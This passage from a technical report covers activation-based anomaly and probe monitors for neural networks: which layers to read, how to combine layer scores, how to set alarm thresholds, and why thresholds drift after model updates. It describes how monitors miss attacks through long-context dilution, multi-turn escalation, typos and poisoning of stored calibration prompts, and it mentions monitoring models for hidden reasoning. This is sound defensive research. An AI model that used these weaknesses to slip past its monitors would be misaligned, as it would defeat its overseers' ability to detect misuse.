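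Each layer is computed from the one before it, so no layer can contain information about the input that earlier layers lacked. A late layer can still be better for detection, because processing makes some information easier to use. For example, a bicycle and a motorcycle differ at an early layer in many small combinations of edges, and these differences may barely affect a Mahalanobis distance, while near the output the same difference may lie along a single direction.

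This argument applies to a layer's full output, but detectors usually reduce that output to one vector. In a language model, an early layer's last-token vector may reflect little beyond the last few tokens, while a late layer's is more likely to reflect the whole prompt. In many image networks, each early-layer vector describes a small patch of the image. Averaging these vectors over all positions may preserve the information that a coin is present, but little about where it is. A monitor that uses this average would probably miss the moved coin in CoinRun, even though the layer's full output contains the coin's position.

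### Comparisons on image models

Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested layers one at a time in seven kinds of image model. ImageNet photos were the in-distribution data, and four OOD datasets showed plants and animals, scenes (two datasets) and textures. To score a layer, the researchers passed its activation through the network's output head, the part that normally turns the last activation into class scores, and took the highest class probability. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they compared the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog":

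S(x) = max over classes c of exp(cos(I(x), T_c)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(I(x), Tₖ)/τ)

Here I(x) is the layer's activation after CLIP's final projection, T_c is the vector for the text about class c, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. An image with a low S(x) counts as OOD.

Most of the models did best at their final layer, with a few exceptions such as layer 3 of DINOv2 (an image model trained without labels), which had a lower miss rate than the layers around it. Averaging the scores of several layers helped more than switching to a different single layer, and the largest gains came from combinations of three to six layers that included the final one. Such a combination cut a mid-sized CLIP model's miss rate from 42.3% to 30.7%, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Much of the gain came from textures, where the miss rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but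 on one of the scene datasets it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The miss rate barely changed for a larger CLIP model or for transformers trained on labelled images.

Karmacharya and colleagues found a more mixed pattern with SAID, their sparse-autoencoder method. They computed its score separately at layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 (the final layer) of an ImageNet transformer. The final layer worked best for NINCO, which contains new classes that look similar to ImageNet's, and for ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings. Earlier layers worked better for textures and for ImageNet-C, which contains photos corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and weather. In a two-dimensional projection, the corrupted photos largely overlapped with clean ones at the final layer, but at layers 4 and 7 they formed clusters by type of corruption. Adding the earlier layers to the final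 one raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset.

In these results, whether a shift is covariate or semantic doesn't predict which layers detect it. ImageNet-R is a covariate shift that shows up best in late layers, and the texture images are a semantic shift that shows up in early ones. A better predictor may be whether the shift changes local detail all over the image, as noise and textures do, or mainly the form of the objects in it.

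Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined 42 layers of a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They computed an energy score directly from each layer's activations a₁, a₂ and so on:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

A confident prediction usually gives a low energy at the output. On out-of-distribution datasets that look very different from CIFAR-10, the output's energy had an average AUROC of 0.912, and the best hidden layer reached 0.960. On similar-looking datasets, the figures were 0.876 and 0.903. The gap was often wider for corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, such as those with fog, where the output scored 0.713 and the best hidden layer 0.967. Early layers did well at detecting corruptions, while the best layers for detecting new classes tended to come later.

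The researchers used labelled OOD images to find the best layer for each test, which a developer could not do for an unknown shift. They also had to choose the direction of the score, because some of the best layers gave OOD images lower energy than familiar ones. Even with these advantages, hidden layers sometimes did worse than the output. In a vision transformer, the best hidden layer scored 0.794 on images similar to CIFAR-10, compared with 0.909 for the output.

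Early layers work best on some medical images. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, scored each layer of UniMedCLIP, a medical model related to CLIP. The strongest results came from early layers on microscope images of tissue and from middle layers on brain MRI scans. The researchers attribute this difference to the images, since shifts in tissue images mostly affect fine texture, while brain scans have a larger anatomical structure. *TrustMix* (2026) also reports that in deeper networks, Mahalanobis distance gives a better OOD signal when it uses intermediate layers and not only the last one.

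### How much of the early layers' weakness comes from the readout

Both the CLIP study and SAID used ImageNet photos as normal data and textures as one kind of OOD image, yet their conclusions about early layers differ. One difference between them is the readout, the method that turns a layer's activation into a score. An output head is trained on the final layer's activations, and the same coordinates may mean something else at an earlier layer. Many networks add each layer's result to its input, which keeps the coordinates partly aligned, so the head can still be of some use at early layers. But in several of the models that Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested, early activations passed through the head gave nearly equal probabilities for all classes. With 1,000 classes, the highest probability is then always close to 0.001 and can't separate familiar images from new ones, even if the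 activations themselves could.

The problem is worse in networks whose layers differ in width, where the researchers put a fixed random projection in front of the head to make the dimensions match. Such a projection can roughly preserve the distances between activations, but the head was not trained on the resulting coordinates.

SAID and Guglielmo and Masana's energy score both bypass the network's head. SAID does this by fitting an autoencoder and class averages to each layer's own activations. With both methods, some shifts were easier to detect before the final layer, which suggests that the head obscured some of the information in the early layers.

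An early layer can still perform poorly with a fitted readout, however. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a separate detector on each of six layers of a 24-layer DINOv2 model. Each detector was a small network that learned to distinguish ordinary street scenes from foreign objects pasted into them. The researchers tested the detectors on real road photos containing unknown objects, such as animals. The detectors on layers 1, 6 and 12 did poorly. Those on layers 16 and 21 did best, and the one on the final layer did worse than either.

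Early layers can work well even with the final readout. Rai and colleagues used the same final projection as the CLIP study and still got their strong early-layer results on tissue images.

The choice of statistic also matters for detectors that don't use an output head. On the same transformer and datasets, Karmacharya and colleagues added features from intermediate layers to two other detectors. Detection improved substantially with the nearest-neighbor score but got worse in some cases with relative Mahalanobis distance.

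None of these experiments varies the readout while holding the model, layer and images constant, so we can't tell how much of the early layers' weakness comes from the readout. The results suggest that the readout matters most for low-level changes such as noise, which a fitted score can detect from early layers. For unfamiliar objects, early layers look weak with either kind of readout. The test data also explain some of the disagreement. Three of the four OOD datasets in the CLIP study show new objects or scenes, which favor late layers, and averaging over all four can hide a different result for textures.

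### Which layers track the model's errors

All these comparisons label an image as positive based on its source, whether or not the model gets it wrong. Late layers may be more informative about errors because they are closer to the output. If blur changes the early activations but the late ones look normal, the network may have filtered out the blur, in which case an alarm would be unnecessary. But the same pattern can arise when a network discards something it needed, as the CoinRun agent may have done with the coin's position.

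Uselis and Oh offer some indirect evidence from groups that are rare in a training set, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photos called CelebA. For each group and layer, they compared the average squared distance between training and test photos, d(train, test), with the average among the training photos themselves:

sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|

If both distances are 10, the sensitivity is 0. If the distance to the test photos is 15 and the other is still 10, the sensitivity is 0.5. For rare groups, sensitivity was highest at the penultimate layer and much lower in intermediate layers.

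The penultimate layer was also a poor basis for classifying these groups. Uselis and Oh trained simple classifiers on different layers, using only the original training data, and chose the best intermediate layer with a held-out set. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 56.0% with the penultimate layer and 82.0% with the intermediate one. So the photos differed most from the training data at the layer where a classifier did badly on them. A monitor on the penultimate layer might catch such errors when one on an earlier layer misses them, but Uselis and Oh measured distances and accuracy and did not test a detector.

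### Text models

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2023) reports an early systematic comparison of layers for text. The researchers trained classifiers built on the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and computed anomaly scores at every layer. They used 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, which formed about 180 pairs of in-distribution and OOD data. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer changed with the OOD dataset. In a classifier of film reviews, for instance, performance varied widely between layers for all three scores they tested.

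Those classifiers each had a narrow task. *Layer by Layer* (2025) examined more general uses of language models by comparing layers in three models on a benchmark of tasks that use a text's activation as a summary of its content. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, with an average improvement of between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often around the middle of the network. *Layer by Layer* suggests that middle layers have discarded low-level noise without yet compressing away too much information. A middle layer is therefore a sensible first candidate for monitoring a chatbot, although a layer that summarizes texts well may not give unusual texts high anomaly scores.

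### Combining layers

Since different shifts show up at different depths, a monitor can score several layers and combine the results. The scores first need a common scale. On reference data, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 1 per dimension, so a layer with 2,048 dimensions scores about eight times as high as one with 256, and a plain average would mostly reflect the wider layer. Layers of equal width can also differ in how much their scores vary.

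The usual remedy is to standardize each layer's score s, using the mean m and standard deviation d of that layer's scores on reference inputs held back from fitting:

z = (s − m) / d

The detector then takes the mean or the maximum of the z values. Suppose, for example, that the held-back scores for three layers have means of 100, 200 and 50 and standard deviations of 10, 20 and 5. Each cell for a layer shows the raw score, then the standardized one.

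| Input | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Mean z | Maximum z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 112 → 1.2 | 226 → 1.3 | 57 → 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Blurred photo | 160 → 6.0 | 230 → 1.5 | 51 → 0.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| New object class | 105 → 0.5 | 220 → 1.0 | 70 → 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The early layer's score is lower for the new object than for the ordinary photo, and the late layer's score is lower for the blurred photo than for the ordinary one. The mean of the two raw scores is the same, about 131.7, for the new object and the ordinary photo. After standardization, both the mean and the maximum are higher for the two unusual images than for the ordinary one.

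Averaging z-scores across layers dilutes a departure that appears at only one layer. If one of twelve layers has a z of 4 and the others have 0, the mean is 0.33. But averaging also reduces noise. If the twelve scores vary independently, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a shift of 1 at every layer stands out clearly in the mean, even though no single layer's score is unusual.

The maximum keeps the single large departure at full strength, but gives every layer a chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose each of twelve layers has a 1% false positive rate. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags an acceptable input is

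1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

or 11.4%. Layers of the same network are not independent, so the actual rate could be as low as 1%, if they all flag the same inputs, or as high as 12%, if they never do. To bring the total back to 1% with independent layers, each layer's rate would have to fall to about 0.084%. With bell-shaped scores, that means raising each threshold from a z of about 2.3 to 3.1. The new object would still raise an alarm, but one with a z of 3 would now pass. A developer can avoid assuming independence by computing the maximum for each held-back reference input and setting one threshold on those maxima.

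A simple average of layer scores is a good default when the kind of shift is unknown. Karmacharya and colleagues compared it with the maximum, the minimum and several weighted averages of SAID's layer scores. Some weightings did better on one kind of shift, but the simple average was competitive on both semantic and covariate shifts. Averaging is safer for SAID's similarities than for raw distances because the similarities all lie on the same scale.

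Averaging across layers also makes a detector steadier when familiar and new images are both corrupted, as they would be in bad weather. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested this with DART, a detector that keeps running averages of the activations it classifies as familiar and as new, and compares each image with both. Gaussian noise made the two groups harder to separate at late layers, while blur made them harder to separate at early layers. Single-layer versions of DART sometimes beat the combined version on one corruption but failed badly on others.

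The same paper compared single-layer and multi-layer Mahalanobis detectors. On clean images, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the multi-layer version raised the average AUROC from 0.700 to 0.864 in one network and from 0.356 to 0.884 in a small transformer. But when Lee, Yang and colleagues corrupted both the ImageNet photos and the OOD images, the two versions scored 0.263 and 0.364, both worse than chance. This was because the detectors tended to rate the corrupted ImageNet photos as more anomalous than the corrupted OOD images.

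Combining layers can also hide a useful late-layer signal. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 scored 0.992 on handwritten digits, ahead of the output energy's 0.943. On the similar photos of CIFAR-100, it scored only 0.613, while the output energy scored 0.864. Their best method for combining energies from all layers also did worse than the output energy alone, averaging 0.851 against 0.876 on similar-looking datasets and 0.890 against 0.912 on very different ones.

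A more elaborate method fits a second anomaly detector to the lists of layer scores that inputs produce. This detector can learn which scores normally rise and fall together, so it may flag an unusual combination even when each score is within its normal range. Darrin and colleagues tried this with an isolation forest, which splits the reference data at random until each point is isolated. Unusual points usually need fewer splits. With Mahalanobis distance as the layer score, the isolation forest reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the last layer alone and 0.74 for a plain mean over layers. Across all the underlying scores, the isolation forest averaged 0.92, while the last layer and the plain mean each averaged 0.84.

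Their best result, 0.99, used another score, the cosine similarity between a text and its closest training text. To combine the layers, they measured how central each new list of scores was among the reference lists. The method projects all the lists onto a random direction, finds the share of reference lists on each side of the new list, and keeps the smaller share. It then averages these shares over many directions. A central list has close to half the reference lists on each side, while an outlying list often has almost none on one side. None of these combinations needed OOD examples for fitting.

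Reading extra layers adds little overhead at run time, because the network computes their activations anyway. For the mid-sized CLIP model, Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that memory use rose from 0.57 to 0.63 gigabytes.

### Selecting layers without OOD examples

Including every layer can add noise, so a developer may want to keep only a few. The CLIP study proposes a way to choose them using unlabelled in-distribution images alone:

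1. List the possible combinations of up to five layers, always including the final one. A network with 12 layers has 562.
2. For each combination, average the layers' scores for every in-distribution image.
3. Sort these averages into the bins of a histogram, and let p_b be the share of images in bin b.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p_b log p_b, and choose the combination with the lowest value.

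Entropy is low when most images fall into a few bins. With four bins, shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.59, while equal shares give 1.39. If familiar images have tightly grouped scores, new ones should be more likely to fall outside the group. For the CLIP models, combinations with lower entropy tended to have lower miss rates.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection, since a score that gave every input the same value would have zero entropy and detect nothing. Still, choosing layers by entropy did best in Meza De la Jara and colleagues' own comparison. Choosing them at random did about as well on average as using several other statistics, though the results of random choice varied a lot.

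The method also depends on the number of histogram bins. Rai and colleagues tried between 4 and 64 bins on a brain-scan dataset with fewer than 1,000 in-distribution images, and the AUROC varied by up to 19.3 percentage points. To address this, they compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and average the results. The table compares AUROCs for the final layer alone, selection with a single 16-bin histogram, and selection with all five histograms.

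| Model and images | OOD images | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue | Similar | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue | Very different | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | Similar | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | Very different | 0.086 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue | Similar | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
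| BioMedCLIP, tissue | Very different | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | Similar | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | Very different | 0.490 | 0.607 | 1.000 |

Selection usually helped, sometimes enormously, and using five histograms was safer than using one. But with BioMedCLIP, another medical model, both versions did worse than chance on similar tissue images, while the final layer was close to chance. A developer could not have predicted this from the in-distribution images.

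The best combination of layers also depends on the in-distribution data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues ranked layer combinations by how well they detected OOD images, once with ImageNet as the in-distribution data and once with Pascal VOC, a smaller set of object photos. The ten best combinations in each ranking had many layers in common, but only four combinations were in the top 50 of both. Those four had an average miss rate of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy method chose layers separately for each dataset. A well-chosen fixed combination would therefore have raised the miss rate by only 1.2 percentage points, but finding it required OOD results for both datasets.

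A developer can use reference data to adapt the choice of layers to what is normal, but not to predict which shift will occur. In the SAID experiments, ImageNet was always the reference data, yet the best layer was an early one for textures and the final one for NINCO. The same problem arises when choosing principal components. A developer who cannot predict the shift can hedge by monitoring a few layers spread across the network and recording each layer's score as well as the combined score. When an alarm sounds, a reviewer can see whether the departure appeared only near the input or persisted to the layers closest to the output.

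## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

To turn an anomaly score into an alarm, developers have to choose a threshold. They usually score reference inputs that they held back from fitting and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those inputs would raise an alarm. This method requires no examples of bad behavior.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the target false positive rate is 1% and there are 1,000 held-back inputs. The developers set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among those inputs, and any new input that scores at least that high raises an alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sets thresholds this way, using 1,000 harmless prompts in some experiments and 5,000 in others.

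The resulting rate is only approximately 1%, because another 1,000 inputs would have had a different tenth-highest score. If the held-back inputs are independent and resemble those the model will receive, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 inputs and the threshold at the fiftieth-highest score, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%. Lower targets need more data, because 1,000 inputs are too few to set a threshold that only one input in 10,000 should exceed. Developers of game or robot monitors should hold back whole episodes and count those instead of frames.

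Fitting a bell curve to the scores would give a threshold for any false-alarm rate, however low, but the highest scores often don't follow the curve. Shire and Kim found that in 8 of 9 cases, the 99th percentile of the harmless prompts' scores was higher than it would be on a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. In those cases, a threshold taken from the curve would cause more false alarms than planned.

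The overall alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 2% of prompts are in an uncommon dialect and the detector flags a fifth of them, those alarms add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate.

Developers who have labelled bad examples can set the threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this for supervised probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

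An unsupervised detector's miss rate is unknown, so its developers can only set the threshold by how many false alarms they can tolerate. If reviewers can check 500 false alarms a day and the model receives a million inputs a day, the false positive rate can be at most 0.05%.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one, usually with a very low false positive rate. Consider two detectors:

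- Detector A gives 5% of acceptable inputs higher scores than any bad case, and the other 95% lower scores than any bad case. Its AUROC is 0.95. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is above every bad case, so recall is zero.
- Detector B scores half of the bad cases above every acceptable input, and can't tell the other half from acceptable inputs at all. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches about half of the bad cases.

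Detector B is far more useful as an alarm. Unsupervised scores are prone to detector A's problem, because a few strange but harmless inputs, such as badly formatted files, can look more unusual than any dangerous input.

### When dangerous inputs are rare

Suppose a monitor examines a million inputs, of which 100 are dangerous, with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It raises 45 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

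45 / (45 + 9,999) ≈ 0.45%

or about one in 223. Perfect recall would raise this share only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 4.3% if recall stayed at 45%, though a higher threshold normally reduces recall too.

A second check that uses more compute per input can help, since it examines only the alarms. Suppose a language model reads each flagged input and confirms 90% of the true alarms. The table shows the results if it rejects 99% or 90% of the false alarms.

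| Stage | Inputs examined | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer monitor | 1,000,000 | 45 | 9,999 | 0.45% |
| Second check, rejects 99% | 10,044 | 40.5 | 100 | 29% |
| Second check, rejects 90% | 10,044 | 40.5 | 1,000 | 3.9% |

The second check can't recover the 55 dangerous inputs that the monitor missed, but it makes a lower first threshold practical. If accepting a 5% false positive rate raised the monitor's recall to 70%, the stricter second check would examine about 50,000 inputs and leave 63 true alarms and 500 false ones. The system would catch more dangerous inputs, but the second check would run five times as often. The second check should also use different evidence from the first. If both respond to how unusual an input is, the second will tend to confirm the first's false alarms.

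Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the higher one, and sends anything in between to a Gemini model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of prompts, the weighted error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. The combination could also match Flash's error at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although these comparisons were quite uncertain. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, because Gemini had already computed the activations.

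### What makes a calibrated monitor drift

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while the distribution of scores on acceptable inputs stays the same. New kinds of input can change that distribution, as when a detector raises false alarms on Swahili text or during clean robot episodes. The same inputs can also produce different scores if developers update the model, rewrite its system prompt or change its chat template.

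Some changes are harmless. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

Much of the 2026 evidence on drift comes from supervised probes, and the same change can affect an anomaly score differently.

### Long inputs and multi-turn conversations

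Kramár and colleagues trained probes that differed mainly in how they combined information from all the tokens. They used short prompts to train most of the probes and to choose the thresholds, then tested the probes on prompts filled with code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained an ordinary coding request. The attacks had a harmful request before, after or among the code.

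| Method of combining tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

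The two averaging probes trained on short prompts missed most long attacks because the code in those prompts diluted the request's effect on the average. Taking the maximum score instead caught nearly all of them but raised more false alarms. Averaging scores over ten-token windows and taking the highest average worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

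Multi-turn attacks, in which the user began with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually became openly malicious, remained difficult to detect. The ten-token-window probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. It also flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 6.71% of short harmless cybersecurity questions. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% of the multi-turn attacks, so some of the difficulty was specific to the probes.

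Length affects anomaly scores in the same way. Suppose a detector scores each input by its highest token score, and one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold. If tokens were independent, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would raise an alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Developers can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but each range needs its own held-back inputs.

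### Ordinary typos

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a smaller change. They trained a linear probe to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The probe read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. They then added common typos to the test prompts, such as hitting a neighboring key in the last word or typing a period instead of a question mark, averaging 3.3 character edits per prompt.

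These edits reduced the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925. Changing the threshold could not restore the original performance because the scores of malicious prompts had moved closer to those of benign ones, so a lower threshold would catch more malicious prompts but also flag more benign ones.

The damage was large because the probe read a single token near the edits. A typo changed the direction of the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but within about ten tokens the effect fell below 15% of its original size. David and colleagues therefore ran a separate copy of the computation with a short, fixed text added after the user's message, and read the activation at that text. The copy doesn't affect the model's reply. This reduced the loss in recall from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training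 the probe on prompts with typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

Averaging the last 16 tokens also helped, limiting the loss from these edits to 0.9 points, but the loss was still 4.5 points when every second word had a typo.

David and colleagues found a larger problem when they tested five kinds of probe, without typos, on datasets left out of training. The AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. Testing on new prompts from the training datasets can therefore make a monitor look much better than it will be in use.

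The study's probe mostly missed malicious prompts. The study did not test anomaly scores, but an anomaly detector reading the same token might instead raise false alarms on harmless prompts, because a typo moves the activation away from its usual position. A higher threshold would then reduce the false alarms but also miss some dangerous inputs. Reading a later token, where the activation is less disturbed, might help both kinds of detector.

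### Updates to the monitored model

Shire and Kim measured what happens when developers replace a model but keep the old probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second dataset as well, making 18 cases. In each case, they trained a linear probe on the old model to recognize harmful prompts and set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model's activations for the same prompts.

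The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, which only continues text. In the earlier example of a million inputs, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. The probe's recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. In the one case where the false positive rate fell by more than half, a newer version of the instruction-tuned Mistral model also reduced recall from 73.8% to 36.5%, so the monitor would have raised fewer alarms while missing most harmful prompts.

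The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. It compares the scores of harmful prompts with those of harmless ones, so it stays the same if all the scores shift by the same amount, even though a fixed threshold then flags a different share of harmless prompts. For example, if harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless prompts. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores also rises to 1.2, it flags about 13%.

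Most of the damage came from updates that turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. In the first part of the study, which consisted mainly of such updates, the rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. In the second part, which mostly covered updates to already instruction-tuned models, the rate doubled or halved in 3 of 9. The two parts also formatted prompts differently, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

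Even a small model update can make an alarm threshold invalid. After Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on a safety dataset for 25 steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. More training on either dataset did not make the problem worse. Each result came from a single training run.

### Three ways to check a monitor after an update

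Developers can check a frozen monitor in several ways before they use it on the new model. Shire and Kim compared the following checks:

1. **False positives at the deployed threshold.** Score stored harmless prompts with the old and new models. From the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores, estimate the share above the threshold T. The check reports damage if the ratio of the new share to the old is at least 2 or at most 0.5. With Φ as the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the ratio is

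   G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

   where μ₀ and σ₀ come from the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ from the new one.
2. **Ranking quality.** Score stored harmless and harmful prompts, and report damage if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70.
3. **Generic distribution shift.** Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, to compare the old and new scores of the stored harmless prompts.

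The researchers applied each check at several layers, which gave 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false positive rate on a separate set of harmless prompts had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged monitors it flagged | Undamaged monitors it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| False positives at the threshold | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Ranking quality | 1.9% | 100% |
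| Generic distribution shift | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The ranking check missed nearly all of the damage. The distribution test caught slightly more damage than the threshold check but raised a false alarm on almost half of the undamaged monitors, because scores can change without many of them crossing the threshold. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 93.6% of damaged monitors and clearing 88.6% of undamaged ones.

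The ranking check is still useful because some updates reduce a probe's ability to separate the two groups. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes probes designed to keep working after such updates. These probes take as input the angles between an activation and the same model's activations for a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. After an update, developers run the anchors through the new model and keep the old probe. Bakker and Louizos report that these probes retain their performance better than standard ones, but their main measure is AUROC, so developers would still have to check the threshold.

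### What an update does to an anomaly score

A probe's score changes only if the activations move along the direction the probe reads. An anomaly score such as Mahalanobis distance responds to movement in every direction, so an update to the network that barely affects a probe could make an anomaly detector unreliable.

One of Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models suggests how large this effect might be. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions, the probe's false positive rate was at most 1.44 times its target at any layer. But at the layer they had selected, the average harmless activation had moved a distance of 17.5, with each of the 4,096 coordinates measured in its own standard deviations. As a rough estimate, if the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary inputs averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91.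 The movement adds 17.5² ≈ 306 to that average, or more than three standard deviations, so a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs would flag over 80% of them. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true figure could be very different, but developers should not expect an old reference set's activations to describe an updated model.

An anomaly detector is easier to refit after a model update than a probe, because it needs no labels for bad behavior. Developers first have to check that the updated model still behaves as intended on the trusted inputs. They can then refit the detector to the updated model's activations on those inputs and choose a new threshold.

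### Activation monitors in production

The probes Kramár and colleagues studied informed the ones Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic has a similar system that starts with probes and sends uncertain cases to a language model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's probes use all layers, cover both prompts and replies, and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's use one middle layer and cover only the prompt. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people, not a model pursuing the wrong goal.

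OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors its models' own behavior during internal use at the company. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human response. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, the probes inspect activations at every token the model generates. This is practical only because a probe takes so little compute. The later stages can remove many of the probes' false alarms.

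Anthropic also has reason to read activations because models may increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which would make monitors that read only text less effective (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

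These systems use trained probes or translations of activations, so their adoption is weak evidence of how well an unsupervised anomaly score would work in production. Their layered design would still suit an anomaly score, because it is likely to raise even more false alarms than a probe trained for the task.

### A recalibration procedure

After an update, resetting the threshold is often enough to restore a probe's false positive rate. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each new model and reset the threshold. In the nine cases they tested, the average rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset did not always restore recall. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset.

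The stored prompts need protection. If an attacker replaces 10 of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that score above every harmless one, the new threshold falls among their scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, such a threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Recalibrating on recent traffic instead of a trusted set is risky. Shire and Kim tested a method that resets the threshold after an update so that the monitor keeps flagging the same share of traffic. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the threshold rose too, and recall fell to between 20% and 32%. A monitor recalibrated this way would become less sensitive during an attack.

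A developer can combine these lessons in the following procedure:

1. **Keep trusted inputs in full.** Old activations and scores are of little use for a new model, so store the text, images or recorded episodes themselves. Use separate sets to fit the detector, choose the threshold and test the result. Include long inputs, multi-turn conversations, typos and every language the model serves, and check the false positive rate for each group.
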